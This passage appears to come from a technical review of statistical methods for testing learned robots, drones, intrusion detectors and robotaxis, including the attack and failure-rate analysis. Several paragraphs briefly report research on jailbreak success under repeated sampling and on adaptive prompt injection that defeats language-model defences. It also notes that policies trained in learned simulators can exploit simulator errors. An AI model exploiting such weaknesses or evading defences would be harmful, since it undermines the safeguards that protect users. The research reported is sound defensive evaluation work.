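| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 |

Simulation saved just over 25 percent of the physical trials in the first case and just over 20 percent in the second. It saved none in the third, where the real robot's average score was 0.98, so the simulator had little variation to predict. With the simulator's weight fixed at 1, subtracting its scores only added noise.

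The savings are smaller than expected from the reduction in variance. In the first case the variance fell by nearly half, which would normally narrow a confidence interval by about 28 percent, but the interval narrowed by only 14 percent. The method guarantees its stated confidence at any sample size, which probably accounts for the difference. The guarantee may still be worth having, because in tests on artificial data, the control-variate intervals of Luo and colleagues missed the true value too often when the correlation was very high and simulated data were plentiful.

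The estimate can also be biased because the extra simulated objects came from a separate library. For π0 with four starting positions, the average simulated score was 0.82 on the matched objects and 0.77 on the library objects. The correction carries this difference into the estimate, which is about 0.78, although the robot scored 0.825 in the physical trials. If the library objects are harder than the ones the robot will handle, the estimate is too low, and the confidence interval does not account for this.

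Luo and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA reported a much larger gain for cars. They measured the closest distance to another vehicle at intersections. With 138 matched drives and 781 simulated ones, their estimate was as precise as one from 807 physical drives. The correlation between simulated and physical results was 0.995. But the simulator had rebuilt each scene from recordings of real drives, and the same driving software ran in both settings. A new version of the software might leave the recorded path, where the simulator has less data to work from.

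Their four-legged robot gave the opposite result. The correlation between simulated and real errors in following speed commands was 0.07, and the simulator reduced the variance by 0.3 percent. The team then used 50 of the 200 pairs to train a model that predicts the real error from the simulated one and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. The paper equates the gain with 38 percent more physical tests, but that figure doesn't count the 50 pairs used for training. The variance was only about 6 percent lower than that from simply averaging all 200 physical tests.

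### Learned video simulators

An engineer can spend months making a conventional simulator look like a particular workplace. A video world model avoids that work by using a neural network, trained on recordings, to predict the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's commanded movements. The policy reacts to the predicted images, the network predicts what follows, and a person or another model judges the finished video.

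In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) checked one such model against more than 1,600 physical trials of a two-armed robot. The model ranked eight policies accurately but predicted success rates that were too low. The team also edited the starting images to add unfamiliar objects, toys or coloured cloths. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that a new object to handle would reduce performance the most and an extra toy on the table would reduce it the least. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon and Ye (2026) report a correlation of 0.989 between their video model's results and real-robot evaluations.

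Such agreement can coexist with large errors about how policies fail. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) compared seven world models with a conventional simulator on 20 two-armed tasks. It separated planning failures, such as reaching for the wrong object, from execution failures, such as dropping the right one. The models' frequencies for these failures were off by an average of 16 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model. All seven, including the one that best tracked overall success, also predicted poorly how often each policy would fail at each stage of a task.

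Zhang and colleagues then looked for small changes in a scene, such as moving a basket, that sharply reduced a policy's success. In 95 percent of these tests, the world models underestimated the change in success. A developer relying on the models would overestimate the range of conditions in which the robot works.

Many world models are biased towards predicting success, probably because their training videos contain few failures. In *MiraBench* (2026), a model instructed to show a robot failing to lift a milk carton generated a video of the robot lifting it. Matched physical trials can correct a constant bias. But if a model predicts success in every trial, its predictions have no correlation with real outcomes, so it saves no physical trials. Making a model predict success less often does not necessarily help either. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), training on fresh failures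 reduced the bias by 12 points, but it lowered the model's ratings of successful actions as well as failing ones.

The agreement also depends on which policies the developers used to check it. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the model. This risk is greatest when a policy trains inside the simulator. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), policies from three learned simulators earned unusually high predicted scores but fell over in every test episode.

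### Dividing a budget between levels of realism

Testers can also use set-ups between a pure simulation and a flight at a customer's site. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) defines hardware-in-the-loop testing as testing in which physical hardware, such as the vehicle's computer, interacts with simulated inputs. This can reveal timing faults like those of the landing drone that failed more often on its onboard computer. Engineers from several driving companies pointed out in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) that a simulator adequate for testing route planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. The right set-up therefore depends on which part of the system the team doubts.

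The correction for matched pairs extends to several levels. If $f_0$ is the outcome in the simulator, $f_1$ with hardware in the loop, $f_2$ at a test airfield and $f_3$ at a customer's site, then

$$E[f_3]=E[f_0]+E[f_1-f_0]+E[f_2-f_1]+E[f_3-f_2].$$

The team estimates each term separately. If each trial or pair for term $k$ has variance $V_k$ and costs $c_k$, the team gets the most precise estimate for a given budget by making the number of trials or pairs proportional to $\sqrt{V_k/c_k}$. The following example uses invented costs and variances to show how a drone team might spend $20,000.

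| Term | Variance | Cost of each | Number | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator alone | 0.113 | $0.10 | 4,000 | $400 |
| Hardware in the loop minus simulator | 0.06 | $2 | 650 | $1,300 |
| Airfield minus hardware in the loop | 0.04 | $100 | 75 | $7,500 |
| Customer site minus airfield | 0.02 | $400 | 27 | $10,800 |

The standard error is 3.7 percentage points. Spending the whole budget on 50 landings at customers' sites would give a standard error of 5.7 points for a drone that fails a fifth of the time. Most of the money still goes to physical trials, because the team can run enough simulations for a few hundred dollars.

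The plan depends on variances that the team must guess or estimate from a pilot study. The last row is the weakest because, if outcomes at the site and the airfield differ in 2 percent of pairs, there is a 58 percent chance that none of the 27 pairs will differ. The standard error for that term would then be zero, so the team should use a confidence bound instead.

A team can also use earlier results to choose each test. *Synthesis of Different Autonomous Vehicles Test Approaches* (2018) proposed weighing the information expected from each simulation, augmented-reality test or road test against its cost. Researchers at Purdue University and Virginia Tech have developed a similar idea for military systems. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is needed because contractors,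 developmental testers and operational testers work in separate organisations and at different levels of realism, which makes their results hard to combine.

The group tried its method on an object detector for a car entering a roundabout, as Seif, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Fidelity Testing and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, report. For each requirement, such as working in rain, the program keeps a probability $p$ that the detector meets it. It measures the remaining uncertainty by the entropy,

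$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 when $p$ is one half and 0 when the answer is certain. The program selects a test by weighing uncertainty against cost, updates $p$ by Bayes' rule and stops when $H$ falls below 0.01. At that point it is more than 99.9 percent sure whether the detector meets the requirement. The approach reduced the cost of testing by 41 percent. All the tests were simulations, though, so the experiment did not address how far to trust a simulation over a physical trial, and a program that trusts simulations too much will become certain too soon.

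### Agreement in ordinary and dangerous conditions

Engineers often judge a simulator by how realistic its images or physics are. Zhao and colleagues propose judging it by its effect on the estimated risk. A simulator passes if its failure rate $\hat\theta^s$ is close to the real estimate $\hat\theta^r$ with high confidence:

$$P\left(|\hat\theta^s-\hat\theta^r|<\epsilon\right)>1-\alpha .$$

In their example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4 percent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 percent). The probability that the estimates agree to within 2 percentage points is 83 percent, short of the required 95. After the developers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios and just passes. The team then runs 50,000 simulations and gets a simulated rate of 2.8 percent, with an error of 0.15 points either way. The real rate, estimated from the road data,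 is still uncertain by about 1.6 points either way.

Zhao and colleagues warn that this check can mislead when failures are rare. Suppose a drone fails once in 1,000 landings because low sun blinds its camera, but the simulator renders glare badly and shows only one failure in 10,000. The real drone has a 90 percent chance of completing 100 matched landings without a failure. If every simulated landing also succeeds, the estimated correction is zero and the combined estimate is ten times too low. With perfect agreement in 100 pairs, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of landings that fail only in the real world is still 3 percent.

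A high correlation does not solve this problem, because it depends mostly on ordinary trials. In Luo and colleagues' study, the average closest distance between cars was about 10 metres. A simulator can accurately reproduce the difference between 8 and 12 metres and still be wrong about a near collision, where the tyres may slide and another driver may brake hard. Luo and colleagues accept that their method covers average performance, and they leave rare extremes to later work.

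The team therefore needs matched trials in the dangerous conditions. If low sun affects 1 percent of landings and the drone fails a tenth of those, 50 matched landings in low sun would produce about five real failures. The team can then weight the difference between the real and simulated failure rates in low sun by that condition's 1 percent share of use, as in importance sampling. This adds the missing one failure in 1,000 to the estimate. Recording miss distances as well as failures could reveal a disagreement between the simulated and physical trials sooner.

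Running a dangerous case in several simulators is cheaper than testing it physically, but it only shows whether the simulators agree. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as a genuine defect only if it occurs in all three of its simulators. This filters out false alarms caused by one simulator's quirks, but it cannot reveal a failure that all three miss. For example, simulators that simplify glare in the same way would all show the drone landing safely.

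## Testing when an attacker chooses the inputs

Nobody chooses the weather or traffic to make a drone fail, so testers can use records to estimate how often each dangerous condition will arise. An attacker, however, will look for a situation in which the drone fails and then create it. Suppose the helipad detector mistakes a certain painted pattern for a pad, and the pattern turns up by chance at one landing in a billion. The pattern then adds almost nothing to the failure rate, and random trials will almost certainly never include it. But an attacker who discovers it can paint it beside every pad on the route.

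### Describing the attacker

Past records are a poor guide to how often people will attack, because attackers change their methods once they learn what works. Testers therefore report the probability that an attack succeeds, given an attacker with stated powers. They specify what the attacker knows (such as whether the attacker has a copy of the neural network), what the attacker can access (such as the digital image or only the objects in front of the camera), and how much effort and how many attempts the attacker is allowed.

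Some conditions remain outside the attacker's control. Let $A$ be the set of attacks within the stated limits, $w_i$ the share of use in condition $i$, and $\theta_i(a)$ the probability of failure in that condition under attack $a$. If the attacker cannot choose the condition, the risk is

$$R(A)=\max_{a\in A}\sum_i w_i\,\theta_i(a).$$

The tester averages results over the conditions the attacker cannot choose and takes the worst case over the conditions the attacker can choose. In this invented example, an attacker places one of two markings near the parcel drone's landing pad.

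| Marking | Day (70% of landings) | Dusk (20%) | Night (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 4% | 20% | 3.5% |
| A | 30% | 20% | 20% | 27% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 80% | 25% |

An attacker who has to leave the marking in place all week would choose A and make 27 percent of landings fail. One who can place it for a single landing would choose B at night and succeed 80 percent of the time. The ordinary failure rate of 3.5 percent greatly understates the risk in both cases. As with any search for failures, a tester who tries many markings should retest the most successful one.

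*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) shows that a detector's performance can depend heavily on what the attacker can do. The detector uses network traffic and electrical measurements from a power grid to identify the type of attack, if any. On the easiest test, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.96 out of 1. The score fell to 0.67 when an attacker could query the detector and slightly alter the electrical measurements, and to 0.34 when the attacker could also alter the network data.

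These attackers edited the detector's inputs directly, in ways a real grid might not allow. Even when the team required every false reading to obey a simplified model of a simulated grid, though, an automated search cut another detector's score from 0.97 to 0.33. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual lists robustness against adversarial inputs among the things to evaluate, and results like these are meaningful only with a description of the attacker.

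### Success over repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K .$$

If each attack attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p=0.01$, this is 63 percent after 100 attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), which examines attempts to make chatbots break their rules, uses the same formula and warns that it may not hold when attackers adapt or targets differ in difficulty.

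Differences between targets make repeated attempts on one target less successful than the formula predicts. Suppose 2 percent of cars misread an altered sign half the time and the rest always read it correctly, so the attack succeeds 1 percent of the time on average. An attacker who tries 100 randomly chosen cars once each has a 63 percent chance of at least one success, but an attacker who picks one car at random and tries it 100 times has only a 2 percent chance.

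*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes such differences with a beta distribution, whose parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the average success rate and how much it varies between targets. For many attempts on one target, the probability of success is about

$$1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,K^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=9.9$ the average is again 1 percent, but the probability is only 21 percent after 100 attempts and 37 percent after 1,000. The independent formula gives over 99.9 percent after 1,000.

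Learning has the opposite effect. If an attacker starts with a 1 percent chance of success and gains one percentage point after each failure, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 90 percent, compared with 18 percent if the chance stays at 1 percent. The defender can also learn. If the operator has a 10 percent chance of noticing each failed attempt and shuts the attacker out after noticing one, an attacker whose chance stays at 1 percent has a 9 percent chance of ever succeeding. Testers should therefore attack the same target repeatedly, report success against the number of attempts, and record how many attempts the operator noticed.

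### Intrusion detectors and false alarms

Many industrial networks have a learned intrusion detector, which raises an alarm when messages or sensor readings look unusual. Suppose a network produces a million events a day and ten of them are attacks. The detector catches 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of ordinary events. It will raise about ten true alarms a day and about 1,000 false ones. With $\pi$ as the share of events that are attacks, $d$ as the detection rate and $f$ as the false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is real is

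$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}=\frac{9.9}{9.9+1{,}000}\approx 1\%.$$

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argued on this basis that the false-alarm rate is what limits a detector's usefulness. Even if the detector in the example caught every attack, 99 percent of its alarms would still be false. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that the field still had no clear understanding of how low the rate must be.

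The rule for trials without a failure requires about 300,000 independent ordinary events without an alarm to show that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000. The network produces that many events in a few hours, but those hours may include no maintenance, start-up or change of shift, so the test has to run long enough to cover them.

### Water and power testbeds

Researchers can't attack a city's water supply to test a detector, so they use smaller plants. The best known is SWaT, a working water-treatment plant in Singapore. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) reports that SWaT purifies five gallons a minute in six stages. The paper also describes WADI, a water-distribution testbed, and HAI, a testbed that combines power generation with water treatment.

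The SWaT dataset covers seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks, recorded from 51 sensors and actuators. *SRLR* (2025) reports that about 12 percent of the nearly 450,000 test readings were taken during attacks. With this mix, over 99 percent of the alarms from the detector in the base-rate example would be real, whereas 99 percent of its alarms would be false in the network with ten attacks a day. A tester can use the SWaT results to estimate the detection and false-alarm rates, but has to recalculate the share of real alarms for the plant in question.

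Consecutive readings are not independent trials, but counting whole attacks instead can overstate a detector's performance. If any alarm during an attack counts as a detection, a program that raised alarms at random on 1 percent of readings would catch 95 percent of attacks that last 300 readings. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of earlier surveys of industrial security data, therefore recommends reporting results both by reading and by attack, along with false alarms per unit of time and the delay before detection. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which detectors' rankings changed substantially with the measure and the test procedure.

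Of the 83 datasets in the review, 39.8 percent come from physical testbeds and 15.7 percent from operating sites. Only 8.4 percent follow an intrusion from its early stages to the disruption of the plant. A detector that does well on the other datasets may detect a disturbed process without detecting the intrusion that led to it.

Hoque and colleagues also tested a detector on recorded traffic from electrical substations, divided into 7,107 two-minute windows. It raised false alarms in 2.4 percent of ordinary windows, or about 17 a day. An engineer could investigate that many from one substation, but probably not from each of a hundred. The detector caught 87 to 98 percent of attacks that disturbed the pattern of messages, but only 11 to 35 percent of those that changed the values inside them. It read only the message headers, which do not contain those values, so more training would not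 have helped.

In a simulated grid with 118 connection points, the team compared two checks for detecting falsified readings from the grid's estimated state. One flagged unexpected changes over time, and the other flagged states unlike those in normal operation. The team ran 50 attacks at each of several speeds. At the slowest speed, the first check caught 14 percent of the attacks and the second caught 48 percent. The second check caught every attack at the faster speeds, though 50 detections out of 50 are compatible with a miss rate of up to 5.8 percent.

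### Keeping later data out of training

Developers often shuffle a dataset, train on a random part of it, and test on the rest. If the data was recorded over time, this puts near-copies of the test examples in the training set, because readings half a second apart are almost identical. It also means a detector can be trained on attacks from June and tested on attacks from May, although a detector in service can't be trained on future attacks.

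*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) brought this problem to wide attention with a study of 129,000 Android apps from a period of more than three years. Published malware detectors had F1 scores as high as 0.99, but the team found that much of this apparent success came from mixing later apps into the training data and using test sets with an unrealistic share of malware. An extended version (2024) found that detectors may not perform consistently over time even if developers retrain them.

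Recent studies of intrusion detectors have found the same problem, though its size varies. When Hoque and colleagues shuffled 1,529 half-second windows, their detector scored 0.96. It scored 0.93 when they kept blocks of time together, an average of 0.88 when they repeatedly trained on earlier data and tested on the next block, and 0.80 on the final quarter of each recording. Four other types of model also did worse in time order, and the one that relied most on recent history fell furthest, from 0.99 to 0.87. Even the lower scores may be too high, because each type of attack came from a separate recording and the detector could have learned to recognise the recording rather than the attack.

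*Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) kept whole recordings together instead. Its detector caught 81 percent of attacks when training and test data came from different recordings and 93 percent after random splitting. The F1 score stayed at 88 percent because random splitting also produced more false alarms, so a reader who saw only that score would have missed the difference. When the detector had access to timestamps, it caught over 99 percent of attacks with either split, since the date alone was enough to identify them.

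Testing a detector on traffic recorded after its training data does not by itself show whether it can detect new kinds of attack. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) trained detectors on the earliest 70 percent of each type of traffic and tested them on the rest, so every type in the test had also appeared in training. It also left each type of attack out of training in turn.

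| Detector | Known attacks detected | Robustness to small deliberate changes | New types of attack detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.5% | 98.5% | 70% |
| XGBoost | 99.8% | 98.2% | 37% |
| Neural network | 96.2% | 80.3% | 18% |

Random splitting would have put the detection of known attacks at 99.9 percent or more for all three detectors. That error is small compared with the drop in detection for new types of attack. To estimate how well a detector will detect next year's attacks, a tester has to hold back whole types of attack from training, as well as data from later dates.

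### Physical attacks as designed experiments

An attack on a camera may work from one angle in sunlight and fail in all other conditions. A physical trial should therefore be a factorial experiment, with distance, angle, light and type of attack as factors. It also needs an unattacked control at every combination of distance, angle and light, because a camera may fail to read a distant sign even when nobody has tampered with it.

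*Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection* (D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a small test car and a stop sign. The experiment varied the distance and the type, size and position of a patch on the sign, which gives 225 combinations. Three of the five patch types were computer-designed patterns, and the other two were plain white and black squares. For the largest patches, the table gives the detector's confidence, from 0 to 1, that it saw a stop sign.

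| Distance | No patch | Average change, plain squares | Average change, designed patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.78 | −0.25 | −0.35 |
| 0.38 m | 0.71 | −0.25 | −0.30 |
| 0.45 m | 0.85 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| 0.60 m | 0.79 | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| 0.90 m | 0.90 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

At the closest distance, a plain square produced about 70 percent of the designed patches' effect just by covering part of the sign. From 0.45 metres, the designed patches did no better than plain squares. Without the plain squares, the team might have credited the whole drop to the designs. The smaller differences mean little because each combination had only one 15-second recording, made with the car standing still.

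Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, tested two attacks on a number-plate reader, with an unattacked plate as the control. They photographed the plate from a grid of positions in four kinds of light. The more disruptive attack reduced correct readings by 49 percent overall and by 60 percent in full sunlight, but increased them by 35 percent at night with a camera flash. The attack's effect therefore depended on the light, an interaction which the overall figure doesn't show. An attacker who can choose when to drive past the camera could choose full sunlight and get the 60 percent reduction. When the researchers added the same attack digitally to photographs of the unattacked plate, correct readings fell by 72.5 percent, so a purely digital test would have overstated the attack's effect.

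*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison on production cars. The team tested published sign-hiding attacks on four popular car models, with three drives for each of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. The cars read every unaltered sign. The attack worked on every drive in two combinations and never worked in the other 28, for an overall success rate of 6.7 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers. The team reports that it could not calculate statistical significance for individual combinations, because the three results in each were identical. An exact confidence bound can still be calculated, but three drives establish little. When an attack fails on all three, its true success rate could still be as high as 63 percent.

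Wang and colleagues also found that the rate was low partly because three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after detecting it briefly. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once. If each attack succeeds half of the time at each of ten independent moments, the hiding attack works on 0.1 percent of drives and the false-sign attack works on 99.9 percent. Testers therefore cannot use the success rate per image as the success rate per drive.

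Later results fit this explanation. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports an attack that makes two commercial systems detect traffic signs where there are no real ones. It succeeded in 97 percent of trials, with ten drives for each scenario. The gap between 6.7 and 97 percent shows that a car that resists one kind of attack may be open to another. It does not measure progress by attackers, because the cars and methods were different.

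Other work on whole vehicles confirms that component tests can overstate or understate an attack's effect. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites attacks that made a detector miss over 70 percent of objects but had no effect on the complete driving system. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), which used a full-size vehicle, found that image changes with little effect in tests on recorded data could still cause failures on the road.

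The success criterion needs as much care as the test conditions. *FlyTrap* (2025) tested whether a patterned umbrella could draw in a drone that follows people, from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres. For safety, an operator carried the drone by hand, moving it according to its tracking output. The drone came within 9 metres in every trial, but some trials started closer than that, so the strictest criterion, half a metre, was more informative. One version of the attack met that criterion in all seven trials against each of the two tracking programs it was tested on, while the simpler version never met it.

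### What a failed attack shows

Critics of such testing correctly object that a failed attack proves only that this attacker failed. Results in *FlyTrap* support the objection. One defence raised an alarm on 60.7 percent of attacks, but on only 2.8 percent once the attackers took the defence into account. A second defence still raised alarms on 52 percent of the revised attacks, but it also raised them on 66 percent of ordinary umbrellas.

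Testers can answer part of the objection by using adaptive attackers, who know the defence and adjust to it. Most of the evidence comes from language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) compared an automated search with human testers on a selection of defences. The search succeeded in 69 percent of cases, and the humans together succeeded in all of them. A group also makes more varied attempts than one program, so the difference reflects effort as well as skill. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences that stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks failed against up to half of the adaptive ones. Part of the increase in failures comes from the choice of cases, because the adaptive tests used 40 cases already known to be vulnerable, while the fixed set had 420.

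*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends testing at several budgets, because a weak attack can make a system look robust when only one is tested. The largest budget also checks the attack itself. An attacker allowed to replace the whole image should always be able to hide the helipad, so if the attack succeeds only 20 percent of the time at that budget, it is faulty, and its failures at smaller budgets are not evidence of robustness. If success rises steadily to 100 percent as the budget grows, a low rate at a small budget is better evidence of robustness, though a better attack could still succeed more often.

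Only a mathematical guarantee covers attackers whom nobody has thought of. Randomised smoothing is one way to get one. The classifier receives many copies of an input with random noise added and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and at least a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies would get that answer, no change to the input smaller than

$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

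can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared parts.

The tester estimates $p$ from a sample. If 299 noisy copies of an input all get the same answer, $p$ is at least 0.99 with 95 percent confidence. With $\sigma=0.1$, the guaranteed radius $r$ is then 0.23. Hoque and colleagues used noise of this size against an attacker who could change each of 22 electrical measurements by up to 0.1. The total change can reach $0.1\sqrt{22}=0.47$, twice the radius. To extend the guarantee that far, about 2.2 million noisy copies of each input would all have to get the same answer.

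Hoque and colleagues point out that the method certifies a radius for each input, not an overall score. A tester can report what share of a test set has a radius above some value, but inputs in service may have smaller radii. The guarantee also covers only small numerical changes to the classifier's input. A sticker on a stop sign can change thousands of pixels by large amounts, for a total change far larger than the radius.

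## Measuring failure rates after deployment

Once a system is in service, every mile it drives or landing it makes adds evidence about how often it fails. Waymo's driverless taxis now cover more miles each week than Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo, had driven in total by the end of 2015. Waymo's crash record is the largest public test of whether a learned system fails less often than the people it replaces.

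### How field data differ from an experiment

Testers can decide how many trials in an experiment take place at night or in rain, but once the cars are in service, customers decide where they go. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that 48 percent of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Waymo might crash more often per mile on these streets, or it might drive there more. Telling which would require mileage for each speed limit, which neither Waymo nor the government publishes.

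Companies and private drivers also differ in which crashes they report. A US federal order requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates road safety. Until June 2025 they had to report any physical contact, and one report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. People fail to report about half of their crashes to the police, including a third of those that injure someone.

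The order now sets a minimum level of damage for reporting a crash, so the number of reports can fall without the cars becoming safer. Waymo (2025) explains in its release notes how it handled the change. The company also keeps updating its software, so its record combines results from many versions of the system.

### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo's public safety hub covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares crashes on ordinary streets with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below follow from the percentages it publishes.

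| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Waymo crashes per million miles (95% interval) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.011 (0.002 to 0.032) | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 82% |

The intervals use the same exact method as the bounds on the drone's failure rate, but with the Poisson distribution in place of the binomial and a 2.5 percent chance of error on each side. For three crashes, the limits on the expected number are 0.62 and 8.77, and dividing by 271.3 gives the rates in the table. Human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes, so the data are compatible with a reduction of 85 to 99 percent. This range treats the human rate as known. Ignoring random error in that rate is reasonable because it is based on billions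 of miles, but the range also leaves out any mistakes in how the rate was constructed.

Results for single cities are weaker evidence. The hub shows a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where Waymo had none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 over the same distance, and a fleet with the same crash rate as human drivers would have a 15 percent chance of having none.

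The count of three may also be too low. Waymo counts a crash only if a police report confirms that someone had an incapacitating or fatal injury, and it marks the severity as unknown if it cannot get the report. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal report from June 2026 about a speeding SUV that hit a stopped Waymo. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. Whether that crash counts depends on how the police classified the injury. If ten more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be 78 percent.

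### Building the human benchmark

Most of the work in such a comparison goes into estimating the human crash rate. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and total mileage in the counties where it operates, then keeps only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways.

The benchmark for a fleet should also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because the fleet's record has one entry for each of its own vehicles that crashes. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the rate of 1.9 would make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

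Waymo (2025) added an adjustment for location in March 2025, because dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. The adjustment weights the human crash rate in each area by that area's share of Waymo's miles, just as testers weight failure rates by the operational profile. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet does 70 percent of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 4.8. A fleet with one crash per million miles then has a crash rate 79 percent below the human benchmark. Without the adjustment, the figure would be 64 percent.

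The last adjustment is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68. This raises the human injury rate from about 2.6 to 3.77 per million miles. The estimate is national, and reporting may differ between cities, but even without the adjustment, Waymo's injury rate would be 74 percent lower than the human rate. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those two comparisons are probably slightly too favourable to human drivers.

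Rates of crashes with only minor damage are harder to compare. In a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) could not establish whether its cars had fewer crashes than human drivers when crashes of every severity were counted, because they had no human benchmark with a matching reporting threshold. The present benchmark also does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. If Waymo does a larger share of its driving at night than other drivers do, the comparison understates its relative safety.

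### The insurance institute's study

At IIHS, which US car insurers fund, Teoh and colleagues removed the robotaxi crashes that a person would not have reported, rather than scaling up the human figures to include unreported crashes. They started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Merging duplicates and dropping events that were not crashes, were not on public roads or did not involve the automation left 736 crashes. They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree.

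They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars without a driver. Those cars had driven about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 such crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent interval from 60 to 75 percent.

The comparison with human drivers depends heavily on those judgements. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the sample before the researchers applied this test. Counting all of them would make Waymo's rate 83 percent higher than the human rate, while counting only the 25 definite cases would make it 88 percent lower. The researchers checked their judgements against whether the federal data mentioned the police. Police were involved in 68 percent of the definite cases and 16 percent of those judged too minor. If 16 percent of Waymo's minor cases also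 belonged in the count, its rate would still be 44 percent below the human rate.

| | Waymo, through June 2026 | IIHS, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes, per million miles | | 1.28 against 4.06 (68% lower) |
| Injury crashes, per million miles | 0.67 against 3.77 (82% lower) | 0.28 against 1.49 (81% lower) |

The headline figures of 82 and 68 percent therefore differ mainly because they measure different outcomes. The IIHS total includes crashes that only damaged property, where Waymo's advantage is smaller. In many of those, another driver hits the Waymo from behind. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but they were rear-ended only 40 percent less often, and the 40 percent difference could be due to chance. For injury crashes, the two methods agree closely on the reduction, although both IIHS crash rates are less than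 half the corresponding rates in Waymo's analysis.

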